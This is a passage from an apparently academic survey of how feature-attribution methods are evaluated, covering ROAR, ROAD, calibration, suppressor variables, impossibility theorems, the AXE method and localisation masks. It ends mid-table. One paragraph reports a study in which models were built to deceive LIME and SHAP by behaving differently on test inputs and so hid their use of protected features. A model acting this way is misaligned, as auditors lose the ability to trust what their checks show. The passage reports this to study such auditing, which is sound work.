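A new network can also learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR leaves a blank patch where the object was. A new network can infer the class from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives a bad score to an attribution that located the object perfectly.

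They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable tells us about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where C is the class, M is the mask of removed pixels and x′ is the altered image. The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third term offsets the second, but it is zero if a network can work out the mask from the altered image, as it can when every removed pixel has a reserved colour.

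ROAR would have a similar problem on Baer and colleagues' time series in which the planted pattern is longer in one class than in the other. Removing 60 steps from every series in the order given by a perfect attribution leaves one solid gap in the class with the longer pattern. The other class has a 30-step gap and 30 missing steps elsewhere. A retrained network could tell the classes apart from the gaps alone.

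### Replacements that are harder to detect

Rong and colleagues therefore proposed ROAD, or "remove and debias", which fills in removed pixels so that a network cannot easily detect where they were. Their filling method, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. They report that the ranking of attribution methods then depends much less on whether one removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. They also found that they could skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

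Without retraining, the score again applies to the original network. But filling in removed pixels with realistic values can restore the information that the removal was meant to eliminate. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value and the model uses only the first. Filling in the first pixel from the second leaves the output unchanged, so the first pixel is scored as irrelevant. Replacing it with a constant would show that the model relies on it, but would also create an image unlike any in the training data.

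Sarpong and Commey describe the same choice more generally. One can replace missing features either with reference values chosen regardless of the rest of the input or with values that are likely given the rest. The two methods give the same result only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels rarely are.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAD shares another bias with ROAR, a persistent "blurriness bias", so a score may depend on how smooth a heatmap is as well as on which pixels it highlights. This may be because removing pixels according to a smooth heatmap deletes solid regions, while a grainy heatmap leaves many pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones nearby. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best methods under ROAR tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels spread across the image.

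Rong and colleagues claim two benefits for ROAD, consistency and speed, but neither shows that ROAD tracks localisation. Two versions of a score can be consistent with each other because they share a bias.

Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) also state consistency as their aim in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They treat the choice of replacement method separately from the choice of pixel-flipping test. This is useful because if a benchmark varies both at once, readers cannot tell which one changed the ranking. Baer and colleagues found on time series that the replacement value alone can change the scores.

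However, it may not be possible to separate the choice of replacement from the attribution being tested. If a test of integrated gradients replaces pixels with something other than the method's baseline, it measures something the attribution was not computed to explain. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to ROAD. But a test that uses the method's own baseline may favour that method. More consistent rankings would not show which replacement gives the correct ranking.

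### Keeping the highest-ranked features

Cai and colleagues also question ROAR's finding that popular methods are worse than random. They trace it mainly to features with negative attributions.

The long stroke of a handwritten 7 also resembles a 1, so an attribution for "7" may give some of the stroke's pixels negative values. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so the negative ones remain. In images of a 1, the same stroke has positive values, so ROAR removes it. Only the 7s then contain the stroke, and a new network can learn to identify them by it, even though it barely separated the two digits before removal.

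A pixel can have a negative attribution even when it raises the raw score for the class. In a two-class model, if a pixel adds 0.5 to the raw score for 7 and 1.5 to the raw score for 1, it lowers the probability of 7, because the softmax depends on the difference between the two scores.

Hooker and colleagues' results partly support this diagnosis. When they squared the three basic attributions, which removes the signs, all three moved from below random to slightly above it. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random by much more, which squaring alone did not explain.

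Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them. Their method replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, retrains the network, and treats higher accuracy as a sign of a better attribution. The extended version of the paper (2025) gives results for three image datasets with 90% of the pixels replaced. The next table compares networks trained on the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels with networks trained on the lowest-ranked tenth, which ROAR keeps.

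| Dataset | Attribution method | Accuracy from highest-ranked 10% | Accuracy from lowest-ranked 10% | Accuracy from random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradients | 94.4% | 88.9% | 78.6% |
| MNIST | SmoothGrad | 97.3% | 89.3% | 78.6% |
| MNIST | Integrated gradients | 99.0% | 97.0% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR10 | Gradients | 72.6% | 74.1% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR10 | SmoothGrad | 83.5% | 84.2% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR10 | Integrated gradients | 83.9% | 79.5% | 63.3% |
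| STL10 | Gradients | 60.4% | 62.2% | 60.2% |
| STL10 | SmoothGrad | 62.7% | 65.9% | 60.2% |
| STL10 | Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 60.7% | 60.2% |

In all nine rows, new networks learned at least slightly more from the lowest-ranked pixels than from random ones. This fits the idea that strongly negative pixels carry a lot of information about the class. In four rows, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful than the highest-ranked ones, though one of those differences is within the variation between runs.

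Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and found that this separated attribution methods poorly. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison mixed two kinds of method. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce no negative values, so ROAR handled them differently from the rest, which made ROAR look better at telling methods apart.

To stay closer to the original network, Cai and colleagues also tested a version that retrains only its final layer on 10% of the training images, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They ran this test once keeping the highest-ranked pixels and once removing pixels in order of absolute attribution, then scored each method by the area between the two accuracy curves. Integrated gradients scored 72.5 on MNIST, 20.0 on CIFAR10 and 21.7 on STL10, while SmoothGrad came second with 39.5, 5.2 and 0.9. The removal results were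 less convincing on CIFAR10, where removing 90% of the pixels using integrated gradients left accuracy at 19.7%, slightly above the 19.1% for random removal.

Cai and colleagues checked these scores against the ranking they expected from theory (integrated gradients, then SmoothGrad, then plain gradients) rather than against known feature locations. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.5 for ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for SwinT, a transformer. They attributed the low score to weaknesses in integrated gradients and showed examples where it gave high values to uninformative regions. So they used the score to find fault with integrated gradients on ImageNet, although they had validated the score on small datasets by expecting integrated gradients to do best. Both conclusions may be right, but planted features would have provided independent evidence.

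Keeping the top-ranked pixels still lets the mask leak class information, and may make the leak harder to notice. If a heatmap marked a different corner for each class, whatever the image contained, a retrained network could predict the class from which corner was kept. Such a leak raises the score of a worthless attribution here, whereas under ROAR it lowers an attribution's score. Updating only the final layer makes the leak harder to exploit but doesn't rule it out.

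### Calibrating the model's output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and correct its output. They describe a classifier that recognises a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts, although the tumour is still visible. They call this systematic shift towards certain classes missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and altered inputs.

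Their method, MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores z for an altered input with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the intact input. They recommend a separate correction for each share of missing features, because the bias changes with that share. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than fine-tuning the model on altered inputs did.

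This correction addresses the mechanism that Baer and colleagues suspected in their time series, where a network may assign any damaged series to one class. Suppose a network's confidence in that class is 0.99 after least-relevant-first removal and 0.98 after most-relevant-first removal. The gap is only 0.01, so the attribution appears nearly worthless. If calibration lowers the log-odds by 4 in both cases, the confidences become 0.64 and 0.47, and the gap, which the network's bias had shrunk, grows to 0.17.

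Nobody seems to have tested this on planted features. Sridhar and colleagues designed MCal mainly to improve LIME and SHAP, which compute attributions by altering inputs. They judged it by the shift in class frequencies, by the model's accuracy, and by sufficiency and sensitivity, which are themselves perturbation scores. The improvement in sufficiency is hard to interpret because MCal trains the output to keep the original prediction when features are missing, which is what sufficiency rewards. The score could therefore improve even if the ranking of features stayed the same.

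MCal also makes the same adjustment whichever features are missing. When the tumour has been removed from a scan, the network should become less confident in "tumour", but MCal is still trained to match the prediction for the intact scan. It can remove a network's average bias towards "healthy" without making the prediction for each altered scan accurate.

### Altering every pixel very slightly

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid large alterations by using an adversarial perturbation, a small change designed to make a network fail. They move each pixel value up or down by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in whichever direction increases the network's error. They then restore the original pixels, starting with the most relevant, and score the result as in an insertion test.

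They compared this score with deletion, insertion on a black image and insertion on a blurred image, on 15 combinations of dataset and network. Their main check used two heatmaps that do not depend on the network. Random values should rank last, and an edge detector should rank second to last.

| Score | Edge detector second to last | Random values last | Average rank correlation between combinations | Steps in the expected direction |
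|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.24 | 65% |
| Insertion, black image | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0.35 | 67% |
| Insertion, blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.43 | 65% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.47 | 97% |

The failures of deletion are informative, since a score that often prefers random values to real attributions is unreliable. The new score's results are weaker evidence in its favour, because the way it alters the image goes a long way towards producing them. For a small enough change, restoring pixel i lowers the network's error by about

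ε · |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the error and ε is the size of the change. Every restored pixel should therefore help, which explains why 97% of the steps go in the expected direction. The best possible ranking sorts the pixels by the size of their gradients. SmoothGrad and plain gradients took the first two places on all three datasets, as one would expect from a score that measures gradients.

Such a score favours attributions that, in the earlier investor example, would show where to put the next dollar. It could also miss a planted feature completely. If the pattern is so strong that small changes no longer affect the output, the gradients there are close to zero, even though the prediction would collapse without the pattern.

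Nieradzik and colleagues argue that no definitive ground truth exists for heatmaps, so they based their case on consistency, mathematical properties and repeated tests with different settings. They did not compare the score with planted features. Zheng and colleagues' correction for graphs mostly agreed with known explanations. It also alters inputs only slightly, but it does so by deleting edges, which removes parts of the explanation. Changing every pixel by one step leaves every feature in the image, so the success on graphs is weak evidence that the pixel version tracks localisation.

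## Can the scores diverge even if perturbation only removes information?

Even if a researcher corrected perfectly for distribution shift, so that the model never responded erratically to an altered input, a perturbation score could still disagree with a localisation score. The argument that connects the two scores also depends on how the model uses the planted feature. Four small models illustrate this, each breaking one premise of that argument.

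Two of them use the earlier eight-step series (0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0), with the planted feature at steps 3 to 5, and another uses a weaker version of it. Removing a step sets it to zero, and the degradation score covers three removals. In the original example, the model's confidence was (x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/6, and a perfectly localised ranking scored 0.67.

### When any one step is enough

Let the confidence now be max(x₃, x₄, x₅)/2. It is still 1 for the intact series, but any one of the three planted steps is enough to keep it at 1. Removing steps 3, 4 and 5 in that order leaves the confidence at 1 until the third removal, when it falls to 0. Removing the three lowest-ranked steps has no effect. The gaps are 0, 0 and 1, so a perfect ranking scores 1/3.

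Under the original model, the ranking 3, 7, 8, which contains only one planted step, also scored 1/3. A researcher comparing the two scores could not tell a perfect attribution for one model from a poor attribution for the other.

For the new model, the perfect ranking still gets the highest possible score, 1/3. But a ranking that starts with 3, 4, 7 scores 0 even though it includes two of the three planted steps in its first three positions, because step 5 keeps the confidence at 1. A ranking that starts with three background steps also scores 0, unless it puts all three planted steps last.

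Insertion has the opposite weakness. If we start from a series of zeros, adding any one planted step raises the confidence to 1, so the rankings 3, 4, 5 and 3, 7, 8 get the same insertion score. On this model, a ranking must find every copy of the evidence to do well under most-relevant-first removal, but only one to do well under insertion.

Redundancy also affects the attributions themselves. Occlusion gives all three planted steps a value of zero, because removing any single one changes nothing. Shapley values with a zero baseline give each of them 1/3.

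*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in data. The target Y equals X₁, and X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of X₁. X₂ predicts Y well on its own but adds nothing once X₁ is known. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that two features that largely duplicate each other can both look unimportant if a test fills in removed values from the other features, as ROAD does.

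### When the model uses only part of the feature

Now let the confidence be x₃/2, so that the model doesn't use steps 4 and 5 although they belong to the planted feature. Removing step 3 alone reduces the confidence to 0, so any ranking that puts step 3 first gets the maximum degradation score of 1.

The table compares four rankings under the three models. In every ranking, the three lowest-ranked steps lie outside the planted feature.

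| Three highest-ranked steps | Relevance rank accuracy | Degradation score, (x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/6 | Degradation score, max(x₃, x₄, x₅)/2 | Degradation score, x₃/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3, 4, 7 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

When the model uses only step 3, a ranking with one planted step in its top three ties with one perfectly localised ranking and beats another (4, 5, 3). Unequal reliance on the three steps produced a milder version of this problem earlier, but every planted step had some effect in that case, so the mask still marked the right steps.

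The ranking 4, 5, 3 scores 1/3 both for this model and for the model that needs any one of the three steps. The ranking puts the only step this model uses third, while no order would score better for the other model. The degradation score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but removing only step 3 does, because confidence drops to 0 in this model and stays at 1 in the other.

### When a class has less of the feature

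In half of the datasets Baer and colleagues generated, the two classes contain the same pattern at different strengths. As a small example, suppose a class 0 series has the value 1 at steps 3 to 5, a class 1 series has the value 2 there, and both are zero elsewhere. Let m be the mean of steps 3 to 5, and let the model's confidence be 1 − m/3 in class 0 and m/3 in class 1. The model then classifies both series correctly with confidence 2/3.

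Removing the planted steps first from the class 0 series raises the confidence in class 0 from 2/3 to 7/9, 8/9 and then 1. Removing the least relevant steps first leaves it at 2/3. The gaps are −1/9, −2/9 and −3/9, so a perfectly localised attribution gets a degradation score of about −0.22. An attribution that ranks the planted steps last gets 0.22. For the class 1 series, the same removals lower the confidence to 4/9, 2/9 and 0, and the perfect attribution scores 0.44.

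Zero is a common value here, since five of the eight steps already have it. But a window of zeros, like the damaged patterns discussed earlier, looks even more like class 0 than the original window did.

Replacing the planted steps with 1.5, halfway between the two classes, avoids the problem. The confidence then falls from 2/3 to 1/2 in both cases, as one would expect from a model that no longer has any information about the class, and the perfect attribution scores 0.11 for each class. However, we had to know where the feature was and what it looked like in each class to choose 1.5. A researcher who knew that could check whether an attribution was well localised without a perturbation score.

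This example shows how a class can get a negative score for correct attributions, but it doesn't explain what Baer and colleagues measured. Here the class with the stronger pattern scores higher, whereas in their pooled results it mostly scored lower.

### Suppressor variables

A model may also use a feature that carries no information about the target by itself. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by using age to work out how far a patient's blood pressure is from normal. Age is then a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

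A minimal version appears in work by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The class z is either 1 or −1, and d is a disturbance that is independent of the class. The model receives two features,

x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d,

and its output is x₁ − x₂, which always equals z. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting the class. If the ground-truth mask marks the features that are associated with the class, it marks only x₁.

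Suppose an input has z = 1 and d = −2, so that x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2. The output is 1. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output to −1, the wrong class, while setting x₁ to zero changes it to 2, further on the correct side. For this input, an attribution that ranks x₂ first therefore gets the better perturbation score, although one that ranks x₁ first agrees better with the mask.

Other inputs give the opposite order. With d = 2, zeroing x₁ changes the output to −2, while zeroing x₂ raises it to 3. But x₂ still looks relevant after averaging over inputs. If d is equally often 2 and −2, zeroing either feature throughout the data reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

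Wilming and colleagues derived the average effect for a more general case, in which Gaussian noise affects both features and the two noise terms have correlation c. They simulated pixel flipping by setting a feature's weight in the best linear model to zero. Without x₂, the model's squared error rises by

α²c²s₁²,

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in x₁ and α is the weight that the model gives to x₁. This is positive whenever the noise terms are correlated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, values they use in one illustration, the error rises by about 0.25 without x₂ and by about 1.02 without x₁. The informative feature comes first, but the suppressor still gets substantial credit.

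Correcting for distribution shift would not help here. If d can take any value, the altered input with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0 is an ordinary member of class −1, and the model classifies it correctly. Retraining does not remove the effect either, because in the Gaussian case even the best model is less accurate without x₂. The 12 "uninformative" features in Hooker and co-authors' test of ROAR were also suppressors.

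Wilming and colleagues showed that many attribution methods also credit x₂, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. A few methods give x₂ exactly zero, including Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the minimal example, if both classes are equally common, Pattern gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. This attribution agrees with the mask but gets the worse perturbation score on the input with d = −2. Haufe and colleagues conclude that perturbation scores have the same limitation as many of the attribution methods they are supposed to test.

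### Is it a mistake to credit a suppressor?

Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By that definition, any credit for x₂ is a mistake, and a perturbation score that rewards it is wrong.

One can reply that x₂ is informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ = −1, the class could be 1 with d = −2, or −1 with d = 0, and x₂ shows which. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper on the same kind of data, acknowledges that the suppressor and the target become dependent given x₁. The model also uses x₂, since its output would be wrong for many inputs without it.

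Ewald and colleagues call the two kinds of relationship unconditional and conditional association. Their example is two independent coin flips, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither flip alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it. If importance required an unconditional association, neither feature could be important to a model that predicts Y perfectly from these two features alone. That requirement seems too strict for defining what a model uses. Wilming and colleagues studied only linear data and say that interactions between features will need clearer definitions of importance.

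The definition makes more sense when someone wants to learn about the world from the model. A doctor who reads that age was important might infer that older patients are more likely to have the disease, or might distrust a sound model because age should not matter. In a hiring model, a weight on sex could mean that the model discriminates, or that it removes an effect of sex on some other feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that an attribution doesn't show which. They also mention a developer who wants to know every feature a model uses so that they can drop the others from the training data. That developer needs an attribution that includes suppressors.

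Changing a feature in the world can also have a different effect from changing the model's input. In the minimal example, if the disturbance changes from −2 to 0, both x₁ and x₂ change and the output stays at 1. The perturbation test changes x₂ alone. Subhash and colleagues note that when a loan applicant acts on a listed feature, the output should change. If that feature were a suppressor like x₂, an attribution could pass the perturbation test even though the applicant's action left the output unchanged.

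The choice between replacing missing features independently and conditioning on the others, which came up with ROAD, is also disputed for SHAP. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and co-authors recommend independent replacement because conditioning confuses association with causation, whereas Aas and co-authors prefer conditioning for risk management. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application. Neither option reliably keeps SHAP from crediting suppressors, since Wilming and colleagues found that both versions credit x₂.

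*Scrutinizing XAI* says that the effect of suppressors in practice is difficult to estimate and probably varies between fields. Heatmaps are not a reliable way to find out how often suppressors matter, according to an experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a clue to the class. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it could act only as noise or a suppressor. The third version had no watermark.

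Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images whatever the network had been trained on. The presence of a watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while its relationship to the class during training explained at most 3%. Changing the test data, however, revealed a difference between the networks that the heatmaps barely showed. For networks trained on images where the watermark was a clue to the class, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the test images no longer had that clue. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored 0.89 on both sets of test images.

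### What attributions can predict about a model

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about whether someone who sees only the attribution for one input can infer how the model's output would respond to changes in a feature near its current value. An example is whether raising an applicant's income would increase or decrease their predicted chance of getting a loan.

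Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A model with a single feature shows why these properties are not enough. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Between the baseline and the input, the output might rise steadily, reach 1 halfway and stay flat, or reach 2 halfway and fall back to 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in all three cases, even though a small increase in the feature near the input would raise the output in the first, leave it unchanged in the second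 and lower it in the third.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem persists with many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, they could construct a model that has both. Therefore, no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a true positive rate higher than its false positive rate, so none is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. They criticised a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

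The theorem has several limits:

- It requires a model class that can represent enough piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.
- It doesn't cover plain gradients, which correctly predict the response to sufficiently small changes.
- It is about the worst case among all models of the given class, so trained networks might be easier to predict.
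- It assumes that the baseline extends beyond the range of changes in question. With a single baseline value, it therefore says nothing about replacing a feature with that value, which is what many perturbation scores do.

To see whether trained networks were easier cases for attribution methods, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied individual features by up to 10% of their range and compared the networks' responses with the attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The image result is less surprising given that the experiment altered single pixels slightly and never removed a whole object or pattern.

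The theorem undermines the expectation that an attribution must predict smaller changes because its values add up to the output. It doesn't prove that perturbation scores must disagree with localisation scores, because it concerns predictions made from an attribution, while a perturbation score measures the model's response directly.

For questions about a model's behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply running the model on many altered inputs. They considered the task of detecting whether small changes to a feature affect the output. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of

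1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never report an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, five trials are enough to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in one feature about 92% of the time. For ten features changed together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials.

### Errors of the score and facts about the model

In all these examples, the perturbation test correctly measures the change in output, but using that change to judge where the important features are leads to mistakes.

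For the model that uses only step 3, the degradation score is right and the mask is an inaccurate description of the model. The low score for 4, 5, 3 correctly shows that the ranking placed the only useful step too late. The high score for 3, 7, 8 correctly shows that the ranking put step 3 first, but not that steps 7 and 8 matter.

When x₂ is a suppressor, the model's dependence on it is also real. But it would be wrong to conclude from this that x₂ by itself indicates the class, or that changing x₂ in the world would change the class.

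When the model needs only one of the three steps, and any of them will do, no single step is necessary, and the unchanged confidence reflects this accurately. But the ranking 3, 4, 7 should score higher than three background steps, because it includes most of what the model can use. Removing groups of steps together would show that the planted feature matters as a whole.

The negative score for class 0 is an error of the test, because the same model and attribution got a positive score when the replacement value was 1.5. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for measuring feature importance, makes the general point that such scores measure reliance under a particular way of altering the data. If another reasonable way of altering the data reverses the result, the original result is weak evidence about the attribution.

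Ewald and colleagues give a case where the test detects a dependence that never affects a real prediction. Two features are always identical and unrelated to the target, and the model outputs x₁ − x₂, which is always 0 on real data. Shuffling x₁ among the inputs breaks the match between the features and raises the model's mean squared error from 1 to 3. The test correctly detects that the formula depends on x₁, but shuffling x₁ and x₂ together would leave the output at 0 and remove the apparent importance.

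## When the scores disagree, is the localisation score the one to trust?

An attribution is meant to describe the model, while a mask describes the data or an annotator's judgement. This is a reason to question calling a perturbation score a proxy for localisation, which implies that localisation is the real goal.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore separates ground truth about the data from ground truth about the model, and grades attributions only against the second.

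### The objection to masks

*Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) points out that annotated masks are correct only if a network cannot learn to classify from irrelevant objects. Synthetic data have the same weakness. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example in which the importance scores assigned to synthetic data disagree with the decision boundary of a model trained on those data.

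Masks drawn by people also depend on who draws them. In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff argue that reference data reflect choices that often go unreported. For example, two radiologists might disagree about whether the swelling around a tumour belongs in its outline. Switching from one radiologist's outline to the other's would change an attribution's localisation score, even though the model stayed the same.

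Faber and co-authors (2021) developed the objection for graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the problems they found with comparing explanations to a known motif:

- The network may treat one class as its default and look only for evidence of the other. The default class's motif then plays no part in the prediction.
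- Part of a motif may be enough for the prediction, so a correct explanation need not include the rest.
- A trivial explanation, such as a node's nearest neighbours, may match the mask without reflecting anything the network does.
- The network may be poorly trained, or its architecture may force it to process other parts of the graph.

*DT+GNN* (2022) found examples of the first two problems in a graph network built from decision trees, which people can read directly. One task was to decide whether a graph contained a house motif or a cycle. The network learned only what a house looks like and treated cycles as "not houses". In another task, it recognised nodes in a cycle by checking the neighbours of a node's neighbours, so it didn't need the remaining nodes in the cycle.

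A default class can make a correct explanation score poorly on both kinds of measure. If a network labels every graph without a house as a cycle, removing the cycle doesn't change its prediction. The cycle then gets a low perturbation score, and any attribution that correctly leaves it unmarked gets a low localisation score. This may be why the correct motif scored so poorly in Zheng and colleagues' BA-2motifs example, which also involved telling houses from cycles, although distribution shift could have contributed too.

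### Networks that ignore what was planted

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images before they turned to hand-set weights. They planted class-relevant objects in the centre and at the edge of each image and trained a network on these images. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but their test showed that it used only the objects at the edge.

They connect this to the Rashomon effect, the observation that many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information. High accuracy shows that a network found some way to get the labels right, but not which way if there were several.

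The mask for these images marks both objects. Suppose the objects are the same size, and an attribution correctly gives equal values to every pixel of the edge object and zero to everything else. Its relevance mass accuracy is 1, because none of the attribution lies outside the mask. Its relevance rank accuracy is slightly above one half, because the edge object fills half of the top places and pixels tied at zero fill the rest. An attribution that wrongly highlighted both objects equally would score 1 on both measures. Rank accuracy is therefore higher for an attribution that includes an object the network ignores.

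In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tried to control what a network uses. Their framework, SMERF, generates simple images whose labels follow a chosen rule about the objects in them. The experimenter can make the rule more complex while still knowing which objects should matter. They found that existing attribution methods had serious limitations and did worse under complex rules than simple ones.

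This result limits the objection to masks. Attribution methods can miss the relevant objects even when the experimenter has good reason to think that the network uses them, so poor localisation does not by itself show that the network used something else.

### An evaluation without masks or altered inputs

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to both kinds of score. They argue that an evaluation should depend on the input and the model, and should ignore how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Localisation scores use a mask for each image that stays the same whatever the model uses. Perturbation scores depend on altered inputs that may be unlike any real data. In the paper's tests on tabular data, two common perturbation scores also ranked random attributions particularly well.

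Their alternative, AXE, measures whether the highest-ranked features are enough to predict what the model will output:

1. For one input, select the n features with the largest absolute attributions.
2. Find the k inputs in the dataset that are most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input by averaging its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every input, selecting features separately each time, and report the share of correct predictions.

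An example used to illustrate AXE has data in four clusters, centred on the points (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. For the point (2, 2), the nearest neighbours on the first feature all have output 1, so AXE gives about 1.0 to an attribution that ranks this feature highest. The nearest neighbours on the second feature come from two clusters with different outputs, so an attribution that ranks the second feature highest gets about 0.5. A perturbation score that adds a little noise to one feature gives both attributions zero, because small changes don't move the point across the model's decision boundary.

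Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions on a protected feature such as sex or race, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that the attribution method uses, so the method attributed its decisions to a harmless feature. In all ten combinations of dataset and deceptive model, AXE scored attributions that named the protected feature higher than those that named a harmless one. A perturbation score that alters the top-ranked features failed to do so in three combinations, and one that alters the lowest-ranked features failed in seven.

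A model can behave one way on real data and another way when someone tests it, which is a weakness of perturbation scores. But AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature can predict the output without the model using it.

Suppose a lending model uses an applicant's sex, and the data also include a job title that almost always reveals it. Applicants with the same job title would nearly always get the same decision, so AXE would give a high score to an attribution that identified the job title as the reason for the decisions. In the tests above, the harmless features scored between 0.68 and 0.77 and the protected feature scored at least 0.95, so the harmless features were clearly not close substitutes for it. An auditor would often have the harder task of checking a model whose data do include a close substitute.

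The requirement to ignore unrealistic inputs makes this problem unavoidable. If two features are identical throughout the data, a model that uses one gives the same outputs on real inputs as a model that uses the other, so no score based only on those outputs can distinguish the models. Changing one feature at a time would reveal the difference, but only by creating inputs that never occur.

AXE also agrees with the mask on the suppressor example, where the output is x₁ − x₂ and x₂ is independent of the class. If AXE used only the top feature and that feature were x₂, it would do no better than chance, even though the model depends on x₂.

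Rawal and colleagues restricted their work on AXE to tabular data, and the method doesn't transfer easily to time series with planted patterns. If a pattern occurs at steps 40 to 70 in one series and at a random position in the others, comparing all the series at steps 40 to 70 mostly compares the pattern with noise. AXE can add useful evidence about tabular models, but it can't settle a disagreement about which pixels or time steps a network uses.

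### Better overlap with brain tumours

A study of brain scans shows how differently the scores can respond to a change in training. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which multiplies each feature map in a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the results and keeps the positive values.

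Akter and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained using Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). CGC rewards a network when flipping or cropping an image changes the heatmap in the same way, and it doesn't use tumour outlines. They split the data by patient into five parts and reported averages over the five test sets.

| Score | Better | Ordinary network | CGC network |
|---|---|---|---|
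| Pointing game | higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
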